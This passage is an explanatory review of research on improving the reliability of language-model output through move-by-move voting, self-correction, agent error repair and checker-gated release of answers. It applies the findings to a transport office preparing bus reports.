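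The MAKER system solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle by making a separate request to a language model for every move. The model receives a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. It doesn't see the reasoning behind earlier moves, so the context stays short. The software repeats the request until the model has given one answer three more times than any other, then passes the position from that answer to the next request. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in those cases too.

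If each answer is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other, a vote that requires a lead of *k* picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of three would give about a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and solved the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model for its time.

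Checking every move also kept the cost down. In the paper's formula, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per request, because two long answers seldom match exactly.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true here. In two runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice. But one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting, and Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task.

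Office work rarely comes in steps like these. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided it into moves, so they tested whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could make one. The position of the disks also contains all the information needed for the next move, and moves are easy to compare. Two drafts of section 2 of the bus report would never match word for word, so a person or a program would have to judge whether they agree.

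Voting also makes errors more likely when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the brief is so vague that 60% of drafts wrongly take "cost" to mean purchase price. A single draft has a 40% chance of reading it correctly, but a vote that requires a lead of three would choose the right reading only 23% of the time. Requiring a larger lead would lower that further. Asking the office what it meant would resolve the ambiguity.

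### Models that check their own answers

The simplest automated check is to have a model review its own answer, but early tests of this were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again without outside information. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

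Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the known right answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This sets *f* to zero, since the model never revises a correct answer. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. Huang, Chen and colleagues also had copies of a model debate their answers. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and a majority vote reached 88.2%.

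These models are long out of date, and newer ones do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of problem. One was SAT, in which the model must find values that make a logical formula true. Finding them can be hard, but checking them only takes substitution. The table compares the SAT results with those for multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

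| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | BBEH, first answer | BBEH, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

On SAT, no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On the BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy stayed almost the same. The answers it made wrong were 38% of those it had got right at first. The same model also did worse after revision in Codenames, a word game with no single right answer, where it changed its first clue about 99% of the time.

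Stav and colleagues didn't test long pieces of writing. Their results suggest that a model could usefully recheck the sums in the bus report, but give less reason to ask it whether its own argument is convincing.

Results for open models are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared first and revised answers from 29 of them on yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics and questions about causes. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on the reading questions. Zhang breaks the change in accuracy into two parts:

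change = (share wrong at first × share of those repaired) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled)

This is the break-even condition applied to whole answers. It explains how a model can lose accuracy even when it is much more likely to repair a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. But 89% of its first answers were right, so it repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159.

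The wording of the request also matters. When 11 models were tested on the reading questions, all five of Zhang's instructions lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, and pressing the model to change its answer did more harm than good.

One remedy is to let the model revise only some answers. Zhang trained a program to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model revised everything and 86.0% with the program. For another model, on the questions about causes, the program blocked useful revisions that would have raised accuracy by almost 28 percentage points. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the records are not enough to confirm that every test was independent of the training data.

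### Successful repairs in failed tasks

An automated check can also be right about a step when the task as a whole remains unfinished. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that control robots by writing code. In one set of 100 trials, each model had ten attempts at a sequence of five goals, such as picking up a block and stacking it. The code failed to run at some point in 65 trials. The agent later ran code without an error in 62 of those trials, but it completed all five goals in only three of the 62.

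An automated check that tested only whether the code ran would therefore have counted 62 recoveries. An agent could also write valid code that left the block on the table, and 24 of the 30 trials with no code error and a usable record failed too.

In a household task, DeepSeek's model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub. Every command was valid, but the soap had to go in the tub's basin, which the simulator treats as a separate object. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake at first, then succeeded by moving the soap to the basin.

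Huang, Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap when a model reviewed nine boxes it had drawn to estimate where objects were in an image. Six of the boxes extended beyond the edge of the image. The review fixed this in all six, but afterwards none of the nine overlapped the right area well enough to pass.

A task can also succeed despite an error that nobody repairs. *MASIF* (2026) examined errors in individual steps that did not stop multi-agent systems from completing their tasks. The agent that made the error repaired it almost immediately in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. Many of the other errors had no effect or were corrected by chance. The number of repairs is therefore a poor measure of a checker's value, and an office can measure that value only by comparing finished work with and without the checks.

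### Releasing an answer once it passes

Many automated systems use a check to decide when to stop. One model proposes an answer, and a second scores it and comments on it. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, until an answer passes or the system reaches a limit and hands the task to a person. Unlike repeated checks of a single answer, each new attempt creates another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

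Suppose an agent always gets half of its questions right and never gets the other half right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt, the system releases 55% of its answers, and 9% of those are wrong. With up to ten attempts, it releases 83%, and 39% of those are wrong. The extra attempts add only wrong answers, because all the right answers passed on the first attempt.

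Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, prove that allowing more rounds or accepting a lower score never reduces the share of answers released, but can raise or lower the error rate among those answers. They tested this on questions about company financial reports, with GPT-5.4-mini answering and GPT-6-luna scoring each answer from 0 to 1.

Revision raised the share of correct answers from 53.6% in the first round to 78.3% in the second and 88.7% in the tenth. But on harder questions, 13.5% of the answers that reached a score of 0.90 in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first reached it later. With a required score of 1.00, allowing ten rounds instead of one lowered the error rate among released answers from 6.3% to 1.5%. Extra rounds therefore helped only when the required score was high enough.

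Repeated high scores weren't a reliable standard for releasing answers. Cho and Sun set a 5% limit on errors among released answers. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 76.9% of the questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores met the limit but automated only 1.3% of the questions.

Their own method uses expert judgements to choose the rule. For each trial question, the software picks one of three required scores at random and runs the loop until an answer passes, and an expert then judges that answer. After enough judgements, a statistical test approves only rules whose error rate is convincingly below the limit, with at most a 10% chance of approving an unsafe rule. The office uses the approved rule that releases the most answers.

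| Expert judgements | Questions automated, average of 30 trials | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

The increase came from having enough expert judgements to trust a rule that was already available, not from the system getting better at answering questions. The rule releases the first answer that gets a perfect score within ten rounds, and it automates 25% of the questions. With 1,000 judgements, only three of the 30 trials produced enough evidence to approve it, and in the other 27 every question went to a person. With 5,000 judgements, 29 trials selected it.

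The error rate of about 1.20% is also less certain than its consistency suggests, because the trials used the same 1,000 test questions and the usual rule released 250 answers, three of them wrong. The "expert" judgements came from the benchmark's reference answers and a corrected grading program, with some checks by a researcher. Real experts might disagree with each other or miss errors.

On the harder questions, 800 judgements weren't enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit, although the strictest one had an observed error rate of only 1.5%. Cho and Sun show that the number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between a rule's error rate and the limit, so halving the gap requires about four times as many.

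This suits a company that answers thousands of similar questions. At 60 reports a year, the transport office would take almost 17 years to collect 1,000 judgements on whole reports. It could calibrate a check on smaller pieces, such as individual price look-ups, but Cho and Sun's guarantee requires independent tasks, and look-ups from the same report may share a mistake.
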